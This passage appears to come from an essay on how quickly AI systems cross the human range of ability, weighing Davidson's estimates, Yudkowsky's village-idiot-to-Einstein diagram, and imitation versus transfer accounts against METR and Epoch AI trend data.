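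The reviewer thought that evidence from one field could mislead in either direction. It could make the gap look too large, because the range of Go players includes many people who have never practised much, while only the very best can earn a living from the game. It could also make the gap look too small by leaving out the differences between fields. Davidson calls the evidence a low-end estimate, which answers only the second objection. The reviewer also thought Davidson should have used the highest of several lower limits instead of averaging them. If one kind of evidence shows that the gap is at least 100-fold and another shows that it is at least 10,000-fold, then the gap is at least 10,000-fold.

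The reviewer is right about the gap, and the same distinction applies to crossing times. A crossing time measures how long AI takes to cross the human range within one task, so we can't use it to estimate how long AI will take to get from easy jobs to hard ones. Davidson's 10,000-fold estimate also isn't evidence that any single task has a range that large.

Generalist models beat the world's best contest programmers in July 2026 while still playing chess no better than a strong club player. This gap is also some evidence that skills don't carry over freely between tasks, because if they did, generalists would pass people on many tasks at around the same time. Explanations based on compute and money allow for such gaps, because tasks can differ in how much compute they need and how much companies care about them.

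### Learning from human text

Yudkowsky's diagram put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side. In 2025 someone wrote on social media that the main lesson of recent years was how wrong the diagram had been, and Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the two. He later confirmed that by distance he meant the time AI takes to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein. He also pointed out that this stretch was about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that models had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1.

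Five years is very fast compared with chess, but slow by the standard Yudkowsky used in earlier debates, where "fast" meant weeks or hours. The same five years can therefore count against his earlier view and still support the claim that generalists pass through the human range faster than specialised systems did.

His admission started a long online discussion about why models had neither stalled below human level nor quickly surpassed it. One participant argued that the cause was the way language models learn. Pretraining teaches a model to write as people do, and within months it can produce much of what an ordinary person can. To go further it would need examples of exceptional thinking, but the internet has far less writing by people like Einstein than by ordinary people.

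On this view, the distance between an ordinary person and a genius might still be small for some other kind of AI, but language models would cover it slowly because they run out of good examples.

Another participant replied that the measurements show no such slowdown. METR's time horizon kept lengthening smoothly after developers stopped relying mainly on larger pretraining runs, and if anything the trend steepened. Later figures from Epoch AI also show no slowdown, with the top score on its Capabilities Index rising by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

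This is strong evidence against a general slowdown at human level, but it fits a narrower version of the imitation account quite well. Reasoning models learn from their own attempts as well as from human examples. If the gains from imitation run out, models that rely on it should improve more slowly than models with another source of training. The two rates are consistent with that, though reasoning models also use more computation to answer.

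The first participant meant a different kind of slowdown, in which a single training run takes a model from knowing nothing to roughly human level, but each later improvement needs new research by people. Progress can therefore look smooth from one model to the next and still be much slower than the rise within one run. As with AlphaGo Zero's three days, the speed of a single run is not evidence of how long successive systems take to cross the human range.

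A third participant thought that models were using knowledge as a substitute for intelligence. Models need far more examples than people do to learn a new game or concept, but a model that has read almost everything can often compensate with facts and standard methods. If knowledge is a slow substitute for intelligence, models would take longer to cross the human range than Yudkowsky expected, even if a small change in the brain separates an average person from a genius.

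Others questioned whether the two can be separated, since intelligence may consist largely of knowing how to solve problems. The evidence about learning from few examples is also weaker than it looks. A person improves at chess or Go much more from 1,000 games than a program does, but researchers have had little reason to close this gap because programs can easily play millions of games. Game-playing networks are also about a hundredth the size of language models, and larger networks generally learn more from the same amount of data.

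Imitation and transfer are easy to confuse because both start with training on a large body of text. If imitation is the main cause, a generalist model should reach ordinary human level quickly on tasks that people have written a lot about, and slowly on tasks they haven't. It could do this even if nothing it learned about law helped it with chemistry, because the text covers both. If transfer is the main cause, the model should also do well at tasks that are rare in its training data, as long as it has learned something related.

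The slow start on household robots and on ARC-AGI's coloured grids fits the imitation account, because people write very little about how to move an arm or complete such a puzzle. Chess fits it less well, because people have written a great deal about chess, yet GPT-4 played it very badly. GPT-6 Astra's success at simulated chores also counts against the imitation account, though the notes it received weaken this evidence.

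A direct test would be to remove everything about one subject from a model's training text and then teach the model that subject from a few examples. If it learned no faster than a model without pretraining, its usual skill at the subject would have come from imitation. Barnett's invented biographies were such a test for facts, but no comparable experiment has removed a whole skill, such as chess or organic chemistry, from a leading model's training.
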